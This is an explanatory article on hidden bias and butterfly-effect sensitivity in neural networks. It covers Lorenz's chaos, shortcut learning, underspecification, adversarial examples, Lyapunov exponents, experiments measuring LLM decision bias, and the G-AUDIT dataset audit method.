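# Hidden Bias and Butterfly-Effect Failures in Neural Networks: How They Are Detected and Why They Go Unnoticed

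## What hidden bias and butterfly-effect failures are

Hidden bias and butterfly-effect failures are two faults that a neural network can have even when its test results look good. A hidden bias is a systematic, unintended tendency in a network's outputs to favour or disfavour certain inputs, which neither the usual tests nor the network's stated reasons show. A butterfly-effect failure is a large change in a network's behaviour caused by a small change that should not matter, such as rewording a question, reordering the training examples or rounding a number in the last decimal place. Lenders, employers and hospitals use neural networks to sort applications, résumés and scans, so either fault can determine an important outcome for someone who never learns of the fault.

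### From an input to a decision

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication and addition, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The multipliers are the network's weights. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions.

A training program sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples that come with the right answers, and measures the loss, which is how far the outputs are from those answers. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the run, measurement and adjustment many thousands of times. The network can come to rely on any feature of the examples that helps lower the loss, because the procedure doesn't distinguish features it should use from features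 it shouldn't.

Training is partly random because a random-number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The generator starts from a single number, the random seed. Training with the same seed, data, code and arithmetic gives the same network. A different seed gives different weights, but the resulting network usually scores about as well.

A language model is a network that continues text. Software splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then scores every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an early token affects every later one.

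Many networks that sort people or cases produce a score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision, such as approving a loan at 0.50 or above and rejecting it below. This cut-off is called the threshold. Applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions even though their scores are nearly identical, while applicants who score 0.60 and 0.95 are both approved. A language model that must answer yes or no also has a threshold, because its answer depends on which of the two tokens scores higher.

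### What the two terms cover

In ordinary speech, "bias" means unfairness, but research on neural networks often uses the word more neutrally. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute, whether or not the shift is wrong. Such a shift is a descriptive bias, and it is also a normative bias if it is unfair or unlawful.

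One of their results shows why the gap matters. They had language models play a recruiter deciding whom to interview, and one model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. That preference may be sensible if the job is at a clinic whose patients speak Spanish, but it is odd if the job needs no Spanish. It might then amount to favouring candidates by ethnicity, because language ability can act as a proxy, an input feature that carries information about another attribute and so lets a model use that attribute without ever receiving it. The measurement would be the same in both cases, so judging whether the preference is acceptable requires facts about the job and the law that no test of the model can supply.

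A bias is hidden when people don't know the model has it. The bias towards Spanish speakers stopped being hidden when someone ran a test that revealed it, though the network itself had not changed.

Butterfly-effect failures can begin in the input, the training or the computation. Changes to the input are the easiest to try. *Brittlebench*, a 2026 study of how language models respond to altered prompts, found that changes to a prompt's surface form lowered test scores the most, while paraphrases written by a language model had comparatively little effect. It also reports that commercial frontier models had higher average scores than models with openly available weights, but that their scores fell by about as much.

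The phrase "should not matter" in the definition involves a judgement. In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) examine algorithms that treat two very similar people very differently. When the cause is inaccuracy, such as a model that has fitted accidents of its training data, they think the case for removing it is easy. But some small differences do seem to predict outcomes, and then accuracy, equity and proportionality conflict. For example, one more missed payment is a small change to a credit file but may be a real warning. A failure is clear when the change carries no information about the case, such as an extra space or the order in which a prompt lists two answers.

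### From weather models to AI fairness

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the butterfly effect in 1961 while using a weather model with twelve variables. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. He wanted to look at part of a run again, so he restarted the model with numbers from an earlier printout. The printout had rounded them to three decimal places, but the computer had used more. The new run matched the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, until they no longer resembled each other in the second month.

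Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*, reports that one of the numbers Lorenz entered was .506 instead of .506127, an error of .000127. If that error doubled every four days, it would grow 4,096-fold in 48 days, to about .52, which is as large as the number itself. This is consistent with Lorenz's account.

Lorenz showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that this can happen in any system that stays within bounds and never repeats itself. States that differ imperceptibly can grow into considerably different ones, even though the system is deterministic and exactly the same start always gives the same result. The distance between two histories that start close together grows exponentially, roughly as d(t) = d₀e^(λt), where d₀ is the initial difference and λ is a positive growth rate. Lorenz first illustrated the idea with a sea gull.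 The butterfly comes from a 1972 talk by Lorenz, which his colleague Philip Merilees gave a title about a butterfly in Brazil whose wingbeat might start a tornado in Texas.

Lorenz (1972) opened the talk *Predictability* by pointing out that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, a qualification that popular versions tend to drop. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and may at most change the order in which they occur. In this strict sense, a butterfly effect changes individual events without changing how often they happen. Lorenz added that some averages, such as a week's mean temperature, may stay predictable even when a given day's weather is not.

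Training a network can produce a butterfly effect because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers altered a language model's weights by 10⁻⁵ partway through training and compared the altered copy with an untouched one 200 steps later. The two copies had similar loss on held-out text, but their first choice of next token differed in 35.7% of cases, as did 16.2% of their answers on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This closely resembles Lorenz's picture of a system whose averages stay stable while its details change. However, the researchers had chosen a sensitive moment for the change, and they found that sensitivity was concentrated in identifiable windows of training.

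A trained network processing one prompt is less like the weather, since its computation stops after a fixed number of steps. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes the effect of microscopic changes to a language model's input as a staircase. Most changes made no measurable difference to the model's internal representation of the text, but a rare one made it jump. The median instability was exactly zero, while the mean was much higher. Testing a handful of tiny changes and seeing no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will have none.

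Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist, carried the phrase into the study of AI fairness in a paper of 2023, which he revised in 2024. His claim is that apparently minor alterations can lead to large unfair outcomes, above all for people whom the data represent poorly. He connects six factors with the effect:

- small biases or skewed data that enter while developers build a system;
- saddle points in training, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so that a slight nudge can decide where the weights go next;
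- distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data in training and the data in testing;
- biases already present in the data or the algorithm, which the system then amplifies;
- feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from;
- adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input slightly on purpose to force an error.

Saddle points and adversarial attacks fit Lorenz's idea reasonably well, but feedback loops fit it only partly. In Ferrara's example, police patrol the districts with the most recorded crime, the patrols produce more arrests and reports there, and the new records lead to more patrols. A small initial gap between districts grows, as the rounding error did, but it grows in one direction and becomes a lasting difference.

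Several of Ferrara's cases do not fit the butterfly effect at all, including face recognition that works worse for some groups than for others, a health score that took a patient's past costs as a measure of need, and a recruiting tool that disfavoured women. These biases are large and steady, and they remain if the system is run again or a pixel or comma is changed. On Lorenz's account, a flap of the wings changes who is hit by a tornado but not how many tornadoes there are, whereas a bias against women in hiring changes how many women are hired. Even if the original mistake was a single line specifying what the system should predict, as a defender of Ferrara's wording could argue, it was a big change because it altered the output for every patient.

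The loose usage matters in practice because the two faults have different remedies. Ferrara recommends both adding training examples from underrepresented groups, which may reduce bias, and training the model to withstand tiny input changes, which makes its outputs more stable. A developer who does only one may believe that both faults are fixed.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) later tied the phrase to a measurement in simulated societies where language models play the people. The researchers change one component of the simulation and average the resulting shift in some outcome over many random runs. They call the result a butterfly effect when interaction carries a change in individual behaviour up to the whole group. If the group's shift is larger than the individuals' on a common scale, interaction has amplified it. This definition is stricter than Ferrara's because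 it requires a controlled change. It still differs from Lorenz's because averaging over runs cancels any disturbance that only reshuffles events.

### Steady and unstable errors

Measurement science has an older vocabulary for the difference between a lean and a wobble. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard terms of metrology, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. Random error is the part that JCGM defines as varying unpredictably. Write the error on run i as

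eᵢ = b + εᵢ

where b is the steady part and εᵢ the part that changes from run to run. Now compare two runs. The difference is eᵢ − eⱼ = εᵢ − εⱼ, and b has vanished. Repetition cannot expose a steady error, however many runs one pays for, because the same error sits in all of them. Averaging the runs doesn't help either. It shrinks the unstable part and leaves b where it was, and without the right answer for comparison nobody can tell that b is there.

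*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, makes the same point with a shooting range. Someone looking at a target from behind, where the bull's-eye is invisible, can see how scattered the holes are but not whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye or well to the left of it. Similarly, researchers can measure a neural network's scatter by rerunning the model or feeding it near-identical inputs and counting disagreements. This takes little effort because it requires no correct answers. Detecting bias requires known outcomes or a comparison that deliberately varies the attribute in question.

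The analogy with measurement is imperfect because an unstable error in a network need not be random. A model can return the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, but a different answer when the prompt gains a comma, just as Lorenz's computer would have reproduced either of its two weather histories if given the same starting numbers again. Whether an error counts as steady also depends on what is repeated. Suppose a lender's network rejects an applicant whom it would have accepted if training had started from another random seed. The network will reject the application every time the lender submits it, but the decision can change when the network is retrained. Detecting this instability requires retraining the network, which the applicant cannot do.

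The two faults can also combine at the decision threshold. Suppose a hypothetical lender approves applicants who score at least 0.50, and its network scores one group 0.01 too low. Nearly everyone in the group gets the same decision they would have got without the bias. Only applicants who should have scored between 0.50 and 0.51 lose a loan. They make up about one in a hundred of the group if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and several in a hundred if scores cluster around the threshold.

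If the score is also unstable, it might move at random on each run by up to 0.02 in either direction, with every value equally likely. An applicant who deserves 0.505 would then get the loan in 62.5% of runs without the lean and 37.5% with it. A single rejection can't prove the lean exists, because this applicant would sometimes be rejected under a fair score too. The lean changes the odds of rejection, so it shows only over many such cases.

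A loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues gives a similar example. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, pairs of applications with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version and approved the second. This reversal is called a flip, and on its own it looks like a butterfly-effect failure. Across 2,500 applications, however, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more approvals.

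The researchers tested that surplus with McNemar's test, which divides the square of the surplus by the total number of flips. Working back from the significance level they report gives roughly 350 flips, about 220 towards the minority-religion version and 130 away from it. So the decisions were both unstable and biased. If the flips had split evenly, the test would have found no bias, however many flips there were.

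### What an average conceals

People usually summarize a model's quality by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, but this average can miss both hidden bias and butterfly-effect failures. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases, of which 9,700 belong to a large group and 300 to a subgroup. A subgroup is any part of the cases whose results can be measured separately, such as patients from one hospital or applicants for one kind of job. The model is right 96% of the time in the large group and 70% of the time in the subgroup.

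| | Cases | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 9,700 | 96% | 9,312 | 388 |
| Subgroup | 300 | 70% | 210 | 90 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 95.2% | 9,522 | 478 |

The overall accuracy of 95.2% is less than one point below what the model would score if it were as accurate on the subgroup as on everyone else. Yet the model is seven and a half times as likely to get a subgroup case wrong, and the subgroup makes up 3% of the cases but 19% of the errors. Even if the model failed on all 300 subgroup cases, overall accuracy would still be 93.1%. A smaller test makes detection harder. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 30 from the subgroup and about nine of its errors, and nothing would distinguish those errors from the rest unless somebody had recorded who belongs to the subgroup.

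The same accuracy figure can also hide instability. Suppose two versions of the model, trained with different seeds, each score 95.2% on yes-or-no decisions, with 478 mistakes. They agree on every case if they make the same 478 mistakes, but they disagree on 956 people, nearly one in ten, if none of their mistakes overlap.

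## Theory: how unintended rules are learned and small differences grow

Both faults can arise even when the training program works as designed. The program only lowers the loss on its training examples, and it has no information about how the network should treat inputs unlike them.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on programs that choose which algorithm to run on a problem, defines this formally by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature provides information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but no longer does so after deployment. Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on the spurious feature.

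In a hypothetical case, a company trains a network to sort invoices into genuine and fraudulent, with equal numbers of each. The intended feature, whether the bank details match the supplier's record, gives the right answer in 90% of the training cases. Most of the fraudulent examples happen to come from one office, whose scanner leaves a faint mark, and this mark gives the right answer in 95% of the training cases.

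A learner that can use only one feature learns to use the mark, because the mark gives half as many errors as the bank details. It also scores 95% on a test set from the same source. Then the company replaces its scanners, the mark appears equally often on both kinds of invoice, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A network that used the bank details would have scored 90% before and after the change, but a developer comparing the two on the test set would have chosen the one that used the mark.

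Letting the learner use both features doesn't help. If the two features err independently, the best rule for the training data weighs each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the mark and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the bank details. The rule therefore follows the mark whenever the two disagree, so it makes the same decisions as it would with the mark alone. The bank details affect only its confidence.

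A second proper feature that is also right 90% of the time would help, because the two proper features outweigh the mark by 4.39 to 2.94 when they agree. The network would then use the mark only when the proper features conflict, and it would score 98.1% on the test set and 90% after the scanners change.

### Why simple features come first

The network learns the scanner mark because it is more accurate than the alternative. A network can also learn a shortcut instead of a proper rule that is always right, if the shortcut is simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network and an artificial task.

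Each input in the task is a list of entries that are either +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither of these entries predicts the answer on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the right answer in all but a small share of examples. The remaining entries are noise. The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch of examples.

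The network learns the shortcut first. The third entry correlates with the answer by itself, so a small increase in its weight immediately lowers the loss, and its influence grows exponentially. The growth slows when the network answers most examples correctly by a wide margin, because such examples barely change the weights. By then, little training signal is left for learning the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

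The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, so it doesn't cover a shortcut that fails in a fixed 5% of cases. A simplified calculation shows why the share matters. Let q be the share of exceptions, and suppose the network has learned only the shortcut. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no answers, it settles on a probability of 1 − q for the answer that the shortcut indicates. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives the wrong answer. That probability is q for the examples that fit and 1 − q for the exceptions, and its average is

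(1 − q)q + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q).

At the start of training, when the network gives both answers a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5. With 5% exceptions it falls to 0.095, which still leaves something to correct. With 0.1% exceptions it falls to 0.002, which leaves so little to correct that training barely pushes the network toward the proper rule. This fits what LaBonte and Muthukumar report for a fixed share of exceptions. They have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR but keeps the shortcut, and that separate groups of neurons come to implement the two rules.

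Their result is relevant to two popular methods for repairing biased networks. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn shortcuts faster than proper features, which is true in this task. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both but weights them badly in its last layer. That assumption is plausible if exceptions are reasonably common. If they are very rare, the network may have learned too little of the proper rule for reweighting to recover it.

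The XOR task also shows a gap in the formal definition of a shortcut. The network relies on the third entry, but the definition doesn't count that entry as a spurious feature, because the first two determine the answer completely and the third adds no information.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about SGD. It models training examples as players in a game, each strengthening whichever part of the network serves it. In this model, using all the examples for every update favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features.

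The two results may be compatible. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches, which remove most of the randomness, and it describes the network after a limited period of training. The game model describes which features survive random disturbances, and it assumes that the network already has separate parts for different features. Small batches might therefore help a network in the long run, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid shortcuts. The game model also implies that shortcuts are everywhere, whereas core features are unique, so a developer who removes one shortcut should expect others.

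### Many networks fit the same data

In the invoice example, the training data favour the wrong feature. In other cases, the data often don't favour any feature over another, and many different networks fit them equally well. Researchers call this underspecification.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every training example, and the right output is their common value. The model fits the data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have zero loss, both in training and on any test set from the same source. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, these weight pairs give outputs of 1, 0 and 0.5, respectively.

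The random seed determines which model the developer gets. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The gap between them therefore stays at its random starting value however long training lasts.

Different weights don't always mean different behaviour. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network has symmetries that let it represent the same function in many ways. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs, and a layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. To find out whether two networks really differ, researchers therefore have to compare their behaviour as well as their weights.

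A rewarded shortcut tends to produce a steady hidden bias, because the network usually learns it again when the developer retrains with another seed, whereas underspecification tends to produce errors that change with the seed. But if a simple feature and a complicated one fit the data equally well, the preference for simple features may lead training to choose the simple one every time. The bias will then be steady even though the data did not require it.

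### Growth within a single pass

Some small changes have large effects because many tiny contributions add up. Consider a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose someone may change each input by at most ε. The score moves furthest if every positive-weight input goes up by ε and every negative-weight input goes down by ε, and the total shift is then

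ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and steps of 0.01 that all push the output the same way, the shift is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the steps have random signs, most of their effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The chance that random signs all match the required direction is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so nobody would find the large shift by trying random changes.

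The aligned shift grows in proportion to n and the random one only to √n, so the gap between them widens as the number of inputs increases. With a million inputs, as in a large photograph, the aligned shift would be 1,000 and the random one 1. *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrara, 2023) lists both the number of inputs and nonlinearity among the causes of butterfly effects, but the number of inputs can be enough on its own, as it is in the linear score.

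This arithmetic is the classic explanation of adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in adversarial attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced it, proposing that neural networks behave too linearly to resist aligned changes. The paper tested this with a method that calculates how the loss responds to each input value, then moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss. An imperceptible change of this kind changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a picture. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

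The method's success doesn't prove the linear explanation, because a step in the harmful direction can work even if the network is far from linear, provided that the initial slope is a good enough guide. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by computing where the bends lie along the line from an input to its altered version. If the linear explanation were right, both ends of the line would lie on the same piece, but they lay on different pieces, and the network had more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This is strong evidence against the explanation for those networks, though the arithmetic for a linear score remains correct.

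*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a geometric alternative, in which the boundary between two classes tilts until it passes close to the data. The two-input model above can illustrate this. The weights 50.5 and −49.5 add up to 1, so they fit the training data as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. But raising x₁ by 0.01 and lowering x₂ by 0.01 shifts the first model's output by 1.0 and leaves the second's unchanged. The first model is extremely sensitive even with only two inputs, because the training data never vary in the direction of this change and so don't limit how strongly the model responds to it.

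### Growth from layer to layer

Differences can also compound as they pass through the network. If each layer enlarges a difference by a factor of 1.2, then 50 layers enlarge it by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.5% remains after 50 layers.

The growth rate λ in Lorenz's formula is called the Lyapunov exponent. For a difference that goes from d₀ to d_L over L layers, its average value per layer is

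λ = (1/L) ln(d_L/d₀).

Differences grow when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. A growth factor of 1.2 corresponds to λ = 0.18, and a factor of 0.9 to λ = −0.11.

For a very wide network with random weights, theorists can calculate the growth factor in advance. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the standard formula,

χ = σ² E[φ′(z)²],

where σ² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs to each neuron, φ′(z) is the slope of the nonlinear step at the value z, and E is the average over the values that occur. The factor χ applies to squared distances when two inputs are close, so the distance itself grows by √χ per layer. This is why *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) gives the exponent as ½ ln χ.

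When the nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero, its slope is 1 for half the values and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ²/2. Small differences stay the same size from layer to layer when σ² = 2. When σ² = 2.88, χ = 1.44 and they grow by a factor of √1.44 = 1.2 per layer.

Designers can't avoid the problem by making every layer shrink differences, because different inputs would become nearly indistinguishable after enough layers, and the signals that training sends back through the network would fade too. Farid explains that, according to earlier theory, information travels furthest through a random network at the border between growing and shrinking differences. Very deep networks are therefore trainable only near that border, which makes some sensitivity to small differences unavoidable.

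Training makes a network more sensitive to small changes in some inputs than in others. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, trained networks to tell whether points in a plane lay inside or outside a circle. In narrow networks, the exponents were large along the boundary between the classes, where the output has to change quickly. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the exponents were tiny or negative in the middle of each digit's group of images and much larger at the edges. Images with large exponents also had higher error rates. A network can therefore be stable on average and still be very sensitive to small changes in borderline cases.

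Storm and colleagues altered an image of a 9 step by step until it approached the digit 4. The network's sensitivity was low at first, rose near the decision boundary and then fell again. This fits poorly with the linear explanation of adversarial examples, because a linear score would be equally sensitive throughout. However, the ridges of high sensitivity disappeared in very wide networks, so an account based on them may not apply to every design.

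They also found that the total growth at the boundary levels off as networks get deeper. The network only needs to turn the small gap between neighbouring examples of different classes into a clear difference in output. If that requires enlarging the gap a hundredfold, each layer must enlarge it by a factor of 1.58 in a ten-layer network, but only 1.10 in a 50-layer one. We can therefore infer little about a deep network from a per-layer factor measured in a shallow one.

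Multiplying together the largest growth factor of each layer can also overstate how much a network amplifies a difference, because layers may stretch differences in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles differences in direction A and halves them in direction B, and the next does the reverse. The multiplication predicts fourfold growth, but the two layers together leave differences in both directions at their original size.

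Farid measured this effect in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. Training made the individual layers stretch differences more, but the directions of stretching became less aligned from layer to layer. At the end of training, the whole model enlarged differences by at most a factor of roughly a thousand, while multiplying the maximum for each layer gives more than a hundred million. The measurements come from eight short prompts. A twelve-layer model showed the same pattern, but much larger models may behave differently.

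Some parts of a language model can enlarge small differences, while others counteract that growth. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, calculated the effect of each part in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and the blocks that process each token separately could both enlarge differences. Normalization, which rescales the numbers for each token to a standard size, counteracted the growth. A small disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle and shrank in the last layers. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* found that rounding errors can also grow in the early layers, or vanish there.

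### Growth through generated text

Small differences can also grow as a model generates text, because each token affects every later one. Suppose the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and the top two score 5.00 and 4.99. A disturbance that changes the gap by less than 0.01 has no effect on the text, but a slightly larger one can make the software pick the other token.

Jaca and colleagues observed this process by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. They always took the highest-scoring token, so identical inputs produced identical texts. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, the two texts were the same at first, and the difference between the models' internal states could even shrink. Eventually the two runs produced different tokens, after which they diverged quickly.

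The chance of such a split rises with the length of the answer. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in N tokens is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. That is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. In practice, token changes aren't independent, and many only replace a word with a synonym, so these figures are a better guide to differences in wording than to differences in the final answer.

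To find out what carries the disturbance forward, Jaca and colleagues limited the model's attention to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost immediately because the disturbed tokens made up most of the window. With medium windows, the model produced enough identical tokens to push the disturbed prompt out of the window, and the texts stayed the same permanently. Long windows kept the prompt available, which gave the disturbance more chances to affect the output, and the texts separated after a delay.

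Generated text can also become more stable as it goes on. Farid had the small model GPT-2 continue 40 prompts, always taking the top token, and 37 continuations ended in a loop that repeated the same words. The smallest gap between the scores of the top two tokens within a cycle grew from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. A disturbance large enough to change the text early in the loop would often have been too small to change it later. Whether a small difference persists therefore depends on both how fast it grows and how close the scores are when it arrives.

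### Whether this is chaos

Researchers often call these effects chaotic, but they don't all use the word in the same sense. In the strict sense, chaos is the behaviour Lorenz described, in which a process repeats indefinitely under fixed rules, stays bounded and never settles into a cycle. Its Lyapunov exponent is positive in the limit of infinitely many steps. The rule "double the number" also has a positive exponent, because it doubles every difference, but it isn't chaotic, because the numbers grow without bound.

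A network of fixed depth doesn't meet this definition, because each layer has its own weights and the computation stops after the last one. It is a single function with no long-run behaviour. A 50-layer network that enlarges a difference 9,100 times is steep at that point, but steepness alone doesn't make a function chaotic, since simply multiplying by 9,100 is just as steep. Farid therefore accepts only finite-time exponents for the passage through the layers. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* uses "chaotic" more loosely, for a range of tiny input changes in which rounding errors dominate the output.

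Even an extremely long run can fail to show whether a system is chaotic. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) describes simulations of a simplified attention mechanism over a million layers. In two runs, the estimated exponent was positive, but the system also returned to an earlier state to within rounding error, which suggests a repeating cycle. The researchers declined to call those runs chaotic based on the exponent alone.

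Text generation is a better candidate for chaos because it repeats the same step with the same weights. Jaca and colleagues argue that it has the hallmarks of chaos. The generated texts were sensitive to small changes while the internal states stayed within bounds, and plots of when those states came close to earlier ones resembled plots for Lorenz's system. But the texts diverged in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted the divergence badly. They concede that the jumps between tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the overall exponent. Farid lists the exponent for generated text among the quantities nobody has measured.

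One objection in principle to calling text generation chaotic is that two texts can't differ by less than one token, so the difference between them can't be arbitrarily small. Another is that a model that always takes the top token and can see only a fixed number of recent ones has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. But this second objection would also rule out chaos in Lorenz's weather model, which ran on a computer with finitely many states. Scientists call such simulations chaotic because the underlying equations are chaotic, and text generation has no obvious equations of that kind behind it.

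One way to avoid the objection is to remove the step that chooses a single token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a model whose output returns to its input as continuous numbers, so differences can be arbitrarily small. It counts behaviour as chaotic only if the largest exponent is positive and no repeating cycle is found.

The outcome depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. The study proves that differences always shrink at a sufficiently high temperature. It also rules out chaos at a sufficiently low temperature, wherever the most probable token stays clearly ahead of the second. Chaos is possible at temperatures in between. Ordinary text generation isn't continuous, though, so the result shows what the network's feedback can do, not what happens in a normal conversation.

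The two accounts predict different benefits from more precise arithmetic. If differences grow exponentially, halving the initial rounding error delays the separation by only a fixed number of tokens, about seven if the exponent is 0.1 per token. If texts instead separate when a small, roughly constant difference meets a near-tie, halving the difference roughly halves the chance of a swap at each token, and so doubles the expected length of identical text. The jumps that Jaca and colleagues saw fit the second account better, at least until the first token changes.

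Training is also a repeated process, so it can enlarge a small difference. Near a point where the loss has curvature c in some direction, a training step of size η multiplies a small difference in that direction by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the difference halves and changes sign at each step. With c = 21, the factor is −1.1, and the difference grows. It also grows where the loss curves downward, as in some directions at a saddle point. A curvature of −2 gives a factor of 1.2, the same as in the 50-layer example.

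Farid trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that the largest curvature settled slightly above the threshold of 2/η. Curvature above this threshold can make small differences grow explosively, but here the direction of greatest curvature changed from step to step, and the largest growth factor over two steps was between 0.9998 and 1.019. Over 1,000 steps, a difference would shrink by about 10% at the lower end of this range and grow about 12,000-fold at the upper end. Farid describes the range as neutral to weakly chaotic.

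Kwok and colleagues call the early phase of training chaotic because changing a single weight during it was enough to send two otherwise identical runs towards different networks. But the distance between the two sets of weights didn't show the exponential growth that defines chaos and that a linear model of an unstable process would predict.

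## Experiments that change the training data

To find out what caused a bias, researchers can train a network twice on data that differ in one respect and compare the results. If the two networks' behavior differs by more than a new random seed would produce, the change in the data caused it. A test of a finished model can't show this, because any of the many features of its training data might be responsible.

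### Skin markings and rulers

Photographs of skin cancer contain several shortcuts of the kind theory predicts. Clinicians sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious spot, so ink can be more common in pictures of malignant lesions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, a news report of August 2026, describes a model that learned this association and produced 40% more false positives (harmless lesions labelled malignant) when the picture showed markings. The report gives no starting rate, so we can't work out how many patients would get a false alarm. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions similar research in which a model rated several benign moles as more serious because there was ink next to them.

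Rulers can work the same way. Mathias Unberath, who studies AI in medicine at Johns Hopkins University, told the newspaper about a model trained on pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth. A network can score well on such data by detecting the ruler or the camera, but a smartphone photo of a mole taken later provides neither cue. Unberath's example explains how the shortcut arises but includes no measurements.

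### Checking a data set before training

The G-AUDIT method looks for such shortcuts before anyone trains the diagnostic model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded attribute of the cases, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

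Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, which here is the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. G-AUDIT also corrects the score for chance and for the number of categories. Without that correction, the scanner mark in the earlier invoice example, which matches the label in 95% of cases, has a utility of about 0.71. A two-valued attribute that matches the label in 63% of cases has a utility of about 0.05.

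Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input itself. G-AUDIT trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the picture, then tests it on pictures that weren't used in training. If the disease changes the picture, the network might predict the attribute by recognizing the disease. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains one network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones.

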